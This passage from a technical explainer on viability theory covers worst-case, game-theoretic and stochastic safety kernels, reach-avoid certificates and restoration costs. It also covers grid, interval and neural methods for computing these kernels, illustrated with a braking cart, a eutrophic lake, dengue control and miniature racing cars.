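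Tabbara and colleagues also discount the scores, multiplying r and l at time t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. This leaves the sign of V unchanged, but its size now gives information about how soon the system can reach the target. If r never exceeds 0.1 and γ is 0.9, a value of 0.05 means that the system can reach the target within six steps, because by the seventh step the discounted r is at most 0.048.

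Computing V exactly is usually intractable, and ordinary grid methods can label unsafe states as safe. Tabbara and colleagues instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on V, and a guaranteed upper bound too if the controller has finitely many actions. If the lower bound at a state is positive, the system can certainly reach the target safely from there, and if the upper bound is zero or negative, it certainly can't. The algorithm divides undecided regions more finely and repeats the computation, and with discounting it can stop at any time with valid bounds. They tested it on five systems with up to five state variables. The guarantee assumes the model is correct and nothing random happens.

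### A guarantee when chance plays a part

With random disturbances, there may be no policy that is certain to arrive, so the designer looks for one that probably will. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* can prove that a given policy succeeds with probability at least q. It is a function W of the state that meets four conditions:

- W is never negative.
- W is at most 1 at the start.
- W is at least 1/(1 − q) in every forbidden state.
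- Until the system arrives or W reaches 1/(1 − q), W falls on average by at least a fixed amount ε per step.

Suppose a robot is 1 metre from its charger, and a cliff is 20 metres from the charger. At each step, the robot moves a metre towards the charger with probability 0.6 and a metre away from it with probability 0.4. Let W be its distance from the charger in metres. W starts at 1, is 20 at the cliff and falls by 0.2 per step on average. If the robot had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting to the cliff before the charger, the average of W would have to rise above 1, but it can only fall. The robot therefore reaches the charger before the cliff with probability at least 95%. Because W keeps falling on average, the robot also can't wander forever, and it reaches the charger or the cliff in an average of at most 1/0.2 = 5 steps.

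The true probability of success in this example is about 99.98%, so the certificate can be very conservative. A policy may still be good enough even if a designer can't find a certificate for it. The certificate also covers only the time until the system reaches the target. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* addresses what happens afterwards by targeting "robust" states, in which the system has a high probability of staying within its limits for a long time. It looks for the policy most likely to reach one of these states by a deadline.

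### Getting back inside the limits

Recovery after a violation is a problem of the same kind. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin asks how a system that starts outside K can return to it as soon as possible. For a lasting recovery, the target is the viability kernel of K, since returning to K alone may not be enough. The Peruvian waters with extra hake, for example, were within every limit on stocks but outside the kernel.

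A system that is already outside K can't be required to stay in K on the way back, so the designer needs a second, wider set that contains every state the system can survive. For a patient with heatstroke, the wider set would include core temperatures that are above the safe range but not fatal. The system can recover from any state in the capture basin of K's viability kernel within this wider set.

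Kittel and colleagues classify states by whether and how a system can get back to its desirable region. From a "trench" it never can. In an "eddy" it can return repeatedly but always has to leave again. A "lake" poses a dilemma, because the system can stay in the desirable region forever, but only if someone keeps managing it. It can also reach a "shelter", where it would stay desirable without management, but only by passing through undesirable states. Strict limits require staying, which is a poor choice if the management is likely to fail one day and the crossing is short and survivable. In some lakes, one of the options is lost if the choice is delayed too long.

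Comparing ways to return to K requires a measure of how bad a violation is. Luc Doyen and Patrick Saint-Pierre proposed the *minimal time of crisis*, the shortest total time that the system has to spend outside K. Aubin and colleagues apply it to managing renewable resources. The room that is at 16 °C at 5 a.m. and has to be at 20 °C by 8 a.m. can't reach 20 °C until 9 a.m. It is within its limits until 8 a.m., so the minimal time of crisis is one hour.

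### The cost of restoring a lake

Phosphorus from farmland feeds algae, which can turn a clear lake murky. The lake may stay murky even after farmers cut back, because its sediment releases stored phosphorus. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, used a model of such a lake to define *resilience* precisely, a term ecologists had mostly used as a metaphor. The model's state consists of the phosphorus concentration in the water and the rate at which more flows in. The concentration has a ceiling to protect the lake, and the inflow has a floor to protect the farms. Managers can change the inflow only gradually.

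Martin defined resilience as the inverse of the cost of restoring the lake after a disturbance. If the lake would still be in the viability kernel after the worst shock the managers anticipate, the cost is zero and resilience is infinite. If no policy could bring the lake back, the cost is infinite and resilience is zero. States in the kernel can differ in resilience. In one version, the ceiling is 0.5 in the model's units and a sudden shock can add up to 0.15, so the largest shock would take a lake with a concentration above 0.35 over the ceiling. Such a lake has finite resilience even if it is in the kernel.

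The result depends on the cost function, and Martin tried two on the same lake. The minimal time of crisis is a simple choice, but it counts an hour at 19.9 °C the same as an hour at 5 °C. To use a more discriminating cost function, a designer has to decide how much lost farm income a year of clear water is worth. Setting limits avoids that kind of judgement only as long as the system can stay within them. A later study, *Lake eutrophication*, added the phosphorus in the sediment as a third state variable, allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters, and calculated both the restoration cost and the resilience for each state.

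### Changing the system or the limits

When no available action can keep the system within its limits, the designer has to change something else. Shrinking K to its viability kernel doesn't help a system that is already outside the kernel. In *Restoring Viability*, Aubin and colleagues (2011) study two other methods that leave K unchanged. The first corrects the velocities, and the second uses impulses, which change the state in a single jump. The designer can also change K.

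For the cart at the midpoint with speed 1.5, any of these would be just enough:

- brakes that can slow it by 1.125 units of speed per unit of time instead of 1
- a jolt that instantly takes about 0.09 off its speed
- a right-hand wall at 1.125 instead of 1.

Stronger brakes and a jolt help the cart meet the original goal, but moving the limit changes the goal. Changing it is legitimate if the limit was only an estimate of where harm begins. If the "wall" at 1 is a rope 0.2 in front of a real wall, letting the cart reach 1.125 uses up some of the safety margin but still prevents a crash. Similarly, a water authority could reasonably raise its phosphorus ceiling if new measurements showed that the lake stays clear at higher concentrations.

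If the authority raises the ceiling only because the lake has already exceeded it, it has given up the goal, since a ceiling that rises whenever the lake passes it sets no limit. The authority can check for this by asking whether the evidence for the new limit would have been just as convincing while the lake was still below the old one. The people affected may also prefer murkier water to losing farm income. They are entitled to choose that, but the choice replaces the old goal with a new one, and the authority's records should still show that the lake exceeded the old limit.

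## Allowing for disturbances and opponents

A wet spring can wash extra phosphorus into a lake even if its managers do everything right. Most of the kernels described so far leave out such events, because they are defined for systems in which the current state and the controller's actions determine everything that happens next. A designer who wants to allow for disturbances has to specify what they can do, and there are three common ways to do this.

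A *worst-case* model specifies only bounds on the disturbance. The disturbance may take any value within those bounds at any moment, and the controller must keep the system within its limits in every case. Aubin's tyches are disturbances of this kind. Aubin and colleagues have in mind rare, unforeseeable events that follow no statistical law and that a system must avoid at all costs. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should restrict a potentially dangerous action without waiting for proof that it does harm. Bounds are also often easier to find than probabilities. For example, a sensor's maker may guarantee its maximum error without saying how often that error occurs.

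A *game* model replaces the disturbance with an opponent who tries to push the system out of K. It suits problems involving a pursuing aircraft or a computer intruder, because an opponent looks for whatever the defence neglects, and past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do. The calculations are often the same as in the worst-case model, since a guarantee that covers every sequence of disturbances also covers the one an opponent would choose. But the designer must also specify what each side knows when it chooses.

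A *stochastic* model assigns probabilities to the disturbances. It suits disturbances that people have measured many times, such as daily changes in electricity demand. Unlike the other models, it can distinguish unlikely failures from likely ones.

### Who has to choose first

Suppose a system survives each round only if its controller's action, 0 or 1, matches a bit chosen by an opponent. If the controller sees the bit before acting, it can copy it every time, and the system survives forever. If the controller has to act first and the opponent sees its action, the opponent picks the other value and the system fails in the first round. If neither side sees the other's choice, the controller can toss a coin, which gives the system a 50% chance of surviving each round and about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten.

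Viability theory has a separate kernel for each order in which the controller and the disturbance can choose. The *discriminating kernel* of K is the largest closed subset of K in which, for every disturbance, the controller has a response that keeps the state in the subset. The *leadership kernel* is the largest closed subset in which the controller has a single action that does this for every disturbance. In the matching game, the discriminating kernel contains the surviving state and the leadership kernel is empty. The leadership kernel always lies inside the discriminating kernel, because an action that works against every disturbance is also a response to each of them.

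*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) describes the discriminating kernel using a game between two players, Victor, who tries to keep the state in K, and Ursule, who tries to drive it out. Victor's response may depend on Ursule's past and present actions, but not on future ones.

When the state changes continuously, both kernels have a boundary test like the one for viability. Let n be a direction pointing straight out of a set at a state x on its boundary. Then ⟨f(x, u, d), n⟩ is the speed at which action u and disturbance d together move the state outwards. The tests are:

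- discriminating: max over d of min over u of ⟨f(x, u, d), n⟩ ≤ 0
- leadership: min over u of max over d of ⟨f(x, u, d), n⟩ ≤ 0

In the discriminating test, the controller picks the best action for each disturbance. In the leadership test, it picks an action and then faces the worst disturbance for that action.

*Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) gives an example that works as a continuous matching game. The state is a number x that changes at the rate x′ = (u − d)², where the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d, both between −1 and 1. K is the set of numbers x ≤ 0. A controller that sees d can set u = d, and the state never moves. If the controller commits first, the opponent can always choose a d at least 1 away from u, which makes x rise at a speed of at least 1 until it leaves K.

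The order stops mattering under *Isaacs' condition*, which takes its name from Rufus Isaacs, the American mathematician who founded the theory of such games. It requires that, for every state x and every direction n,

max over d of min over u of ⟨f(x, u, d), n⟩ = min over u of max over d of ⟨f(x, u, d), n⟩.

The condition fails in Hochart's matching game because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 when n points towards higher x. The condition holds whenever the velocity is the sum of one term that depends on the action and another that depends on the disturbance, because the best action is then the same for every disturbance.

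*A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) assumes Isaacs' condition and some further conditions on the velocities. It proves that if the controller, Victor, knows Ursula's current choice, Victor can keep the state in the discriminating kernel forever. If Ursula knows Victor's current choice instead, Victor can still keep the state within any chosen distance of the kernel for any finite time. A small safety margin therefore makes up for not seeing the disturbance. The theorem also shows that from every state in K, either Victor can stay in K or Ursula can force the state out by a fixed deadline.

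No controller can see the future, and *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) shows how much difference this makes. It constructs a game in which Victor has more influence early on and Ursula has more later. Ursula must use a strategy that varies continuously with the state. For each such strategy, there is at least one position at the changeover from which the state can stay in K forever, and Victor can reach it in time from some starting states. But he has to know Ursula's strategy in advance, and the discriminating kernel is empty. Tests on historical data can make a similar error if they let the controller use information from the future. A fishery manager whose plan uses the recorded dates of every El Niño will look safer than one who has to set each year's quota without them.

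Such games also have a counterpart to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Suppose a game lasts for a time t and the controller pays a running cost l, such as the distance of the state from K. If the controller can respond to each disturbance, the lowest total cost V(t, x) that it can guarantee satisfies the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*

∂V/∂t = max over d of min over u of {⟨f(x, u, d), ∇V⟩ + l(x, u, d)},

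where ∇V is the gradient of V. V may have corners, so mathematicians interpret the equation in a generalised sense. With the distance from K as the cost, V is zero throughout the discriminating kernel. If the controller has to commit first, the maximum and minimum change places. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) points out that methods based on this equation need a continuous V, which many games of pursuit lack, whereas methods based on discriminating kernels don't.

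Games can include chance as well as an opponent. In *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025), the starting position is random, and neither player learns the state until it reaches a target set. The game still has a well-defined value, which solves a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

### The cart in a gusty wind

Suppose gusts of wind can speed the cart up or slow it down by as much as 0.5 units of acceleration:

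p′ = v, v′ = u + d, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.5.

If the cart is moving right and brakes fully, the worst gust leaves it with a deceleration of only 0.5, half of what it had before. Its stopping distance doubles from v²/2 to v². For v ≥ 0, the discriminating kernel is therefore the set of states with p ≥ −1 and

p + v² ≤ 1,

and for v ≤ 0 it is the mirror image. At the midpoint with speed 1.2, the cart needs a distance of 1.44 to be sure of stopping, so this state drops out of the kernel. At speed 0.9 it needs 0.81, so that state remains.

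The action and the gust add together, so Isaacs' condition holds and the cart doesn't need to measure the wind. On the curved edge of the kernel, full braking is the right response to every gust. The quantity p + v² then changes at the rate v + 2v(−1 + d) = v(2d − 1), which is zero for the worst gust, d = 0.5, and negative for weaker ones. Isaacs called such an edge *semi-permeable*, meaning that the controller can stop the state from crossing it outwards and an opponent can stop the state from crossing it inwards.

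The kernel shrinks as the gusts get stronger:

| Strongest gust | Highest safe speed at the midpoint | Area compared with the kernel without wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 32% |
| More than 1 | None | The kernel is empty |

A system that starts outside the worst-case kernel may still stay within its limits if the disturbance is milder than the worst case. The cart at the midpoint with speed 1.2 crashes if a gust of 0.5 pushes it all the way, but it can stop in time against a steady push of up to 0.28. Suppose the wind is equally likely to have any strength between −0.5 and 0.5. The worst-case kernel is the same whether or not the strength varies over time, but the probability of a crash differs. If the strength stays constant, the probability is 22%. If it changes at random every 0.1 units of time, the gusts largely cancel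 out, and the probability falls well below 1%.

*Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara, 2017) adds uncertainty to the mosquito-fumigation problem and calculates worst-case kernels for a 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. The goal is to keep the infected share of the city's population at or below 0.001% on each of 60 days. The rates at which mosquitoes and people infect each other can change daily within a given range. The city chooses how much to fumigate before it knows the day's rates, so its choice has to work for all possible rates, as in a leadership kernel.

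Widening the range can shrink the kernel but not enlarge it, because any strategy that works for the wider range also works for the narrower one. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara found that the kernel was highly sensitive to uncertainty about how often mosquitoes bite, how easily each bite passes on the infection and how many mosquitoes there are per person. Their model is deliberately pessimistic, since it allows the worst rates in the range to occur on all 60 days. They describe it as one extreme and ignoring uncertainty as the other.

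### Staying inside with a given probability

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) develops an alternative for systems that move in steps. Its *stochastic viability kernel* at confidence level β is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system in K until a final time T with probability at least β.

To find it, let V(t, x) be the highest probability of staying in K from time t to time T, starting from state x. At time T, V is 1 inside K and 0 outside. At earlier times, V is still 0 outside K, and inside K it satisfies

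V(t, x) = max over u of the average of V(t + 1, next state),

where the average is over the possible disturbances. One works backwards from T, and a state belongs to the kernel exactly when its V is at least β. The method assumes that disturbances at different times are independent. If today's wind makes a similar wind likely tomorrow, the state has to include today's wind.

In Doyen and De Lara's example, the state is a whole number that must stay in the set K, which contains −1, 0 and 1. At each step, the controller adds 1 or −1, and then a random disturbance adds 1 or −1 with a probability of 1% each, or leaves the state unchanged. From 1 or −1, the controller can move the state to 0, and no disturbance can then push it out of K in that step. From 0, the controller has to move the state to 1 or −1, and there is a 1% chance that the disturbance then pushes it out of K. Under the best policy,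 the state stays in K for 40 steps with a probability of about 82%, so the kernel is all of K at a confidence level of 80% and empty at 90%. Doyen and De Lara print 67% instead of 82%, because their formula leaves the state at 0 after an undisturbed step that should move it to 1 or −1.

The example also shows that when time advances in steps, the order in which the action and the disturbance are chosen can matter even if their effects simply add. A controller that observed each disturbance before acting could cancel it and keep the state in K forever.

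A designer can choose the policy with the highest probability of staying in K or accept any policy for which that probability is at least β. A threshold leaves the controller free to pursue other aims, but it can violate the independence axiom, as the designer's 5% limit on failure can.

Doyen and De Lara's kernel has a final time, which matters when every step carries some risk. Suppose the risk of leaving K is 0.1% at every step, however well the controller acts. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps would require a risk of about 0.001% per step. If the risk never falls below some fixed positive level, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so the kernel for an endless future is empty at every confidence level above zero.

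A system has a positive probability of surviving forever only if its risk of breaking the limits at each step keeps falling fast enough, for example because it builds up reserves. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves at each step, the risks add up to 0.2%, so the system survives forever with a probability of at least 99.8%. If the risk doesn't fall fast enough, the designer has to state a period along with the probability, such as a 99% chance of staying within the limits for a year.

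### Bounds or probabilities

Critics object that worst-case kernels are often empty or too small to be useful. Doyen and De Lara's example supports this objection. If each disturbance had a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the state would stay in K for 40 steps with a probability of about 99.998%. But a controller that can't observe the disturbances still can't guarantee that the state will stay in K beyond the first step, so the worst-case kernel for all 40 steps remains empty.

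Caution doesn't always reduce performance much, however. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) built controllers for miniature racing cars and treated the rounding errors in their kernel calculations as an opponent. In simulation, this added only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds to laps of about 8.5 seconds. Liniger and Lygeros also concluded from their simulations and experiments that the cars drove more safely, but one of their comparisons doesn't support this. The two cautious controllers broke the track limits in 1 and 6 of 10,000 time steps, and the corresponding ordinary controllers in 0 and 3. These numbers are too small to show a difference either way.

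The main objection to the stochastic approach is that nobody knows the probabilities of rare events accurately. Running a system for n independent steps without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3/n per step. Showing that the risk is below 0.001% per step would therefore take about 300,000 steps without a failure. Small errors also add up over many steps. If the risk per step is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps falls from 37% to about 14%. Even the right probabilities for each moment are not enough for the cart, because its risk depends heavily on how long a gust lasts.

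This objection is strong, but choosing bounds doesn't remove the ignorance that motivates it. The cart at the midpoint with speed 0.9 counts as safe if the designer sets the strongest gust at 0.5, but not at 0.6. Unless something physical limits the wind, choosing between these bounds means judging how likely a gust between 0.5 and 0.6 is.

Worst-case kernels are most convincing when the bound has a physical basis, such as the maximum force of a motor, or when an opponent would exploit any gap. Probabilities are more useful when there are plenty of data and an occasional failure is tolerable. A designer can also combine the two by computing the kernel for gusts of up to 0.5 and estimating how often stronger ones occur. If a stronger gust has a 0.1% chance of occurring at each step, independently of earlier steps, the guarantee has about a 37% chance of holding for 1,000 steps. The cart's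 chance of survival is at least that high and probably much higher, because a single stronger gust will seldom cause a crash. This calculation requires only the probability that a gust exceeds the bound.

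## Computing the kernel

The cart's kernels, with and without wind, follow from a formula for its stopping distance. Few systems have such a formula, so engineers usually compute kernels numerically. The basic method is the *viability kernel algorithm*. For a system that has finitely many states and moves in steps, it works as follows:

1. Start with all the states in K.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set.
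3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

In symbols, if F(x) is the set of possible next states from x, then K₀ = K and

Kₙ₊₁ = {x ∈ Kₙ : F(x) contains at least one state in Kₙ}.

Suppose a small version of the cart has positions 0 to 4 and speeds −3 to 3, all whole numbers. At each step, the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, and the cart then moves by its new speed. K contains all 35 combinations of position and speed.

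The first round removes six states. One is (4, 2), where the cart is at position 4 with speed 2. Even if it slows to speed 1, it moves to position 5, which is outside K. The states (3, 3) and (4, 3) fail in the same way, and so do the mirror images of all three. The second round removes (2, 3) and its mirror image, (2, −3). From (2, 3), the cart's only move inside K is to slow to speed 2 and land on (4, 2), which is no longer in the set. The third round removes nothing, so the kernel has 27 states.

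| Speed | Positions in K | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

After n rounds, the set contains the states from which the cart can stay within its limits for at least n steps. When a round removes nothing, every remaining state has a successor in the set, so the cart can stay in the set forever.

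A set that a round leaves unchanged is a *fixed point* of the algorithm. The cart has many, including the empty set and the single state (2, 0), since a cart at rest can stay at rest. The algorithm finds the largest fixed point inside K. To see why, let D be any fixed point inside K. Each state in D has a successor in D, so no state in D can be the first to be removed, because its successor is still in the set. All of D therefore survives every round. The final set thus contains every fixed point inside K, and it is itself a fixed point.

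The algorithm must stop if there are finitely many states, because every round except the last removes at least one, but it may never stop if the state is continuous. Suppose the state is a number that doubles at each step, and K is the range from −1 to 1. Only 0 can stay in K forever. The first round leaves the range from −1/2 to 1/2, the second leaves −1/4 to 1/4, and no round leaves only 0. The kernel is the set of states that survive every round. Stopping after ten rounds gives a range from about −0.001 to 0.001, in which every starting value except 0 eventually leads out of K.

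### Which side the rounding errors favour

In 1994 Patrick Saint-Pierre published a version of the algorithm for continuous states. It replaces K with a grid of points. The next state rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so it also accepts any grid point within a distance r of a possible next state, where r is the furthest any state can be from its nearest grid point.

This can make unsafe states look safe. In the doubling example, suppose the grid points are ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on, which makes r 0.05. From 0.05 the next state is 0.1, halfway between the grid points 0.05 and 0.15. The algorithm accepts 0.05 as its own successor, as if the state could stay there forever. In reality the state goes through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and leaves K at the fifth step.

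Sources describe the direction of this error differently because they compare the computed set with different kernels. Liniger and Lygeros report that, under some technical assumptions, Saint-Pierre's method gives an inner approximation, a set that lies inside the kernel and so contains only safe states. The kernel in that result belongs to an enlarged system, in which the controller can shift the state by up to r at every step. Tabbara and colleagues warn that on a finite grid the computed set may be neither inside nor outside the true kernel and may contain unsafe states. In the doubling example, the enlarged system's kernel is the range from −0.05 to 0.05, which contains both grid points that the algorithm accepts, while the true kernel contains only 0.

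Computing an inner approximation of the true kernel requires assuming that rounding errors work against the controller. This requires a bound on how fast nearby states move apart. If one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, every state within r of a grid point lands within Lr of where the grid point lands. Liniger and Lygeros let an opponent choose any error up to Lr and compute the discriminating kernel. Their proof assumes a square grid and a finite number of actions. The result covers every state in the cell around a safe grid point, which matters because a real system is almost never exactly on a grid point. Tabbara and colleagues use the same kind of bound to enclose every state reachable from a cell, so their results hold however coarse or fine the grid is.

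The cautious method can instead miss safe states. Liniger and Lygeros state that its result converges to the true kernel as the grid gets finer, but this requires a kernel with some margin for error. In the doubling example, the cautious method finds no safe state on any grid, because even the smallest error pushes the state away from 0.

### A trillion cells

A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 cells if the system has two state variables, and a trillion if it has six. A computer that checks a million cells a second would finish one round in a hundredth of a second with two variables and in nearly 12 days with six. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, put the practical limit of grid methods at three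 or four state variables. A robot arm with three joints already has six, an angle and a speed for each joint.

Liniger and Lygeros computed a kernel with four state variables for racing cars about 10 cm long on a track 37 cm wide. A planner divides the drive into segments of 0.16 seconds and assigns each segment one of 129 fixed combinations of velocity and turning rate, with forward speeds from 0.6 to 3.4 metres per second. The state consists of the car's two position coordinates, its heading and its current combination. The planner plans three segments ahead and picks the sequence that makes the most progress.

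Without a kernel, the planner checks only that each plan stays on the track. The plan that makes the most progress then often ends with the car going too fast for the next corner. With a kernel, the planner considers only plans that can continue, which leaves far fewer to examine. Liniger and Lygeros compared the two approaches in simulation, on grids with points 4 cm apart (66 million points) and 3 cm apart (157 million).

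| Planner | Time to compute the kernel | Median planning time | Longest planning time | Mean lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | – | 43.7 ms | 334 ms | 8.77 s |
| Viability kernel, 4 cm | 5 hours | 0.9 ms | 8.0 ms | 8.57 s |
| Viability kernel, 3 cm | 12 hours | 0.9 ms | 7.6 ms | 8.39 s |
| Discriminating kernel, 4 cm | 44 hours | 0.9 ms | 7.5 ms | 8.60 s |
| Discriminating kernel, 3 cm | 110 hours | 1.0 ms | 6.5 ms | 8.41 s |

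The car needs a new plan every 20 milliseconds, so the planner without a kernel is too slow to use. The other planners do most of their computing before the race, which takes hours or days and produces up to 4.4 gigabytes of stored tables.

When Liniger and Lygeros put obstacles on the simulated track, the discriminating kernel was empty for one layout, partly because the planner's model has no way to stop the car. The controller using the ordinary kernel steered around the same obstacles, so counting every rounding error against the controller had ruled out a drive that was possible.

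Real cars broke the limits much more often than simulated ones. In runs of 200 seconds, the two controllers with the coarser grid came too close to the edge of the track in 42 and 46 time steps, even though their kernels included a margin of 1.5 cm. Liniger and Lygeros attribute this mainly to differences between the cars and the model. A finer grid can't correct those differences, because it only makes the kernel more accurate for the same inaccurate model.

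### Methods for larger systems

One way to handle more variables is to split the system into parts and compute a kernel for each. This is safe only if the parts don't need conflicting actions. Kaynama and Oishi give an example with two variables and one control u between −1 and 1:

x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = x₂ − u,

where both variables must stay between −1 and 1. Each variable on its own can stay within its limits from any starting point, so the separate kernels suggest that the whole square is safe. But at the corner (1, 1), the first variable needs u = −1 and the second needs u = 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially whatever the controller does, unless it starts at exactly 0. The true kernel is therefore only the diagonal of the square where the two variables add up to 0.

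Kaynama and Oishi split the system into two parts, changing the variables so that the control acts on only one. They treat that part's influence on the other as a disturbance, so the result may omit some of the kernel but includes nothing outside it. For a cart carrying two inverted pendulums, which has four state variables, this cut the computing time from 1,098 seconds to 4.27. The result covered 74% of the volume of the kernel computed without splitting. In another example, they split a system with six variables into two parts with three each, so a grid with 151 points per axis needed about 7 million points in total instead of 12 trillion. The method works only for linear systems, the change of variables doesn't always exist, and nobody knows in general how much of the kernel it will miss.

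*Set-propagation* methods represent a whole region by a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, instead of a grid, and calculate how the shape moves and deforms. An ellipsoid in six dimensions takes only 27 numbers to describe. Kaynama and Oishi report that the computation required by their own earlier methods of this kind, for linear systems with convex constraint sets, grows polynomially with the number of variables instead of exponentially. These methods are less general than grids, which can handle constraint sets of any shape, including ones with obstacles in the middle.

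Interval analysis is slower but gives guaranteed results. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, divide K into boxes and calculate where all trajectories from a box can go, with guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. If some control takes the entire box, without leaving K, into a region already proved safe, the box is safe. If every control takes the entire box to states already ruled out, the box is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and tries again.

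The method must start from a safe region. Monnet and colleagues tested it on a car that must not drive off either end of a hilly landscape, starting from small ellipses around states where the car is at rest on a hilltop or in a valley. Finding these ellipses took 10 seconds. Extending them to most of the kernel took 1 hour 23 minutes, for a problem with only two state variables, and left a band of undecided boxes. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

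Chapel and Deffuant use *support vector machines*, a learning method that fits a boundary between two classes of labelled points. They label the points of a grid and fit a smooth boundary to them, which takes much less memory to store than the grid. Because the boundary is smooth, standard optimisation methods can find the actions, which helps when there are many controls. They compute an inner and an outer version of the boundary, and the gap between the two shows how large the error might be. For the boat trying to reach an island, where a formula gives the true capture basin, the true boundary lay between the two versions on a grid of 41 points per axis. This is guaranteed only if the fitted boundary stays close enough to the labelled points. They could usually find settings that achieved this, but such settings are not guaranteed to exist. The method still needs a grid of states to label.

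For robot arms, finding the boundary directly is more efficient. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) uses the fact that if an arm can stay within its limits from a given position and speed, it can also do so from that position at any lower speed in the same direction. This holds as long as the motors are strong enough to hold the arm still in every position. The kernel can then be described by the highest safe speed for each position and direction. For the original cart moving right, this speed is √(2(1 − p)), where p is its position. For an arm, VBOC finds the highest speed from which the arm can still come to rest within its limits for many positions and directions, then trains a neural network to estimate it for the others.

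La Rocca and colleagues tested VBOC on simulated pendulums with one, two and three joints, each with a speed limit of 10 radians per second. They compared it with *active learning*, which repeatedly tests states near the current estimate of the boundary, and with an earlier neural method based on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in the highest safe speed, in radians per second.

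| State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Neural Hamilton–Jacobi method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

The last figure reflects the curse of dimensionality. To finish within six hours, the Hamilton–Jacobi method could use only 12 points per axis. VBOC took less than half an hour to reach the accuracy that active learning reached in six hours. But La Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that the computation it needs still grows exponentially, and it can't handle an arm that touches perfectly rigid objects. The network's errors can go in either direction, so a controller that relies on it may allow a speed slightly above the safe one.

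### Neural solvers for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

Another way to compute the kernel is to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which describes games between a controller and a disturbance. Let g(x) measure how far the state x is from breaking a limit, and let V(τ, x) be the smallest value g reaches over the next τ units of time if both sides play optimally. A state is unsafe if V is zero or negative. For a long enough τ, the safe states approximate the kernel.

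DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, represents V with a neural network. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation (the *residual*), and adjusts the network to reduce it. This doesn't require knowing the correct values in advance. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation required depends mainly on how complicated V is, not on the number of state variables.

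The same paper lists several improvements to DeepReach. Some versions build the condition at τ = 0 into the network, so that training can't violate it. Others guide training with solutions to a simpler linear problem. Another group adds examples from a planner. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the planner computes the best actions over a short period and uses the network's values for what comes afterwards.

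In practice the residual is never zero everywhere. A positive residual pushes the learned V above the true one, which makes unsafe states look safe, while a negative residual only makes some safe states look unsafe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises both equally, so the dangerous error can be as common as the harmless one. Their method trains the residual to be no higher than −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. If the network achieved this everywhere, every state it classified as safe would be safe. The exact solution of the shifted equation is at most ετ below the true V, so with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, any state with a true V above 0.1 would still count as safe. Another term in the training objective keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe.

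Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and a successor to DeepReach on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, including two aircraft avoiding a collision and a drone with four rotors. In every setting, ConDR labelled the fewest unsafe states as safe and had the fewest collisions when it served as a safety filter. It intervened only slightly more often. All the tests covered a single unit of time, so they don't show that the systems could stay safe indefinitely.

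Neural solvers can also be hard to train. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of these solvers can depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Other learning methods are more stable because they discount the future, but discounting changes the values they learn. The paper's method divides time into slices and works backwards from the last. In each slice, it repeats an update that brings any two candidate solutions closer together by at least a fixed factor, so the update has only one fixed point. The factor comes from the step sizes in time and space, so the method needs no discount.

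Lee and colleagues tested the method on a drone with 13 state variables and on a system with 40, far too many for any grid. Its overall accuracy was comparable to that of DeepReach's successors. In the cases where they checked the boundary of the safe set, the method was more accurate there and less sensitive to the learning rate. They proved that the exact version of the method converges to the true V as the steps shrink, but the proof doesn't cover the errors that the neural network adds.

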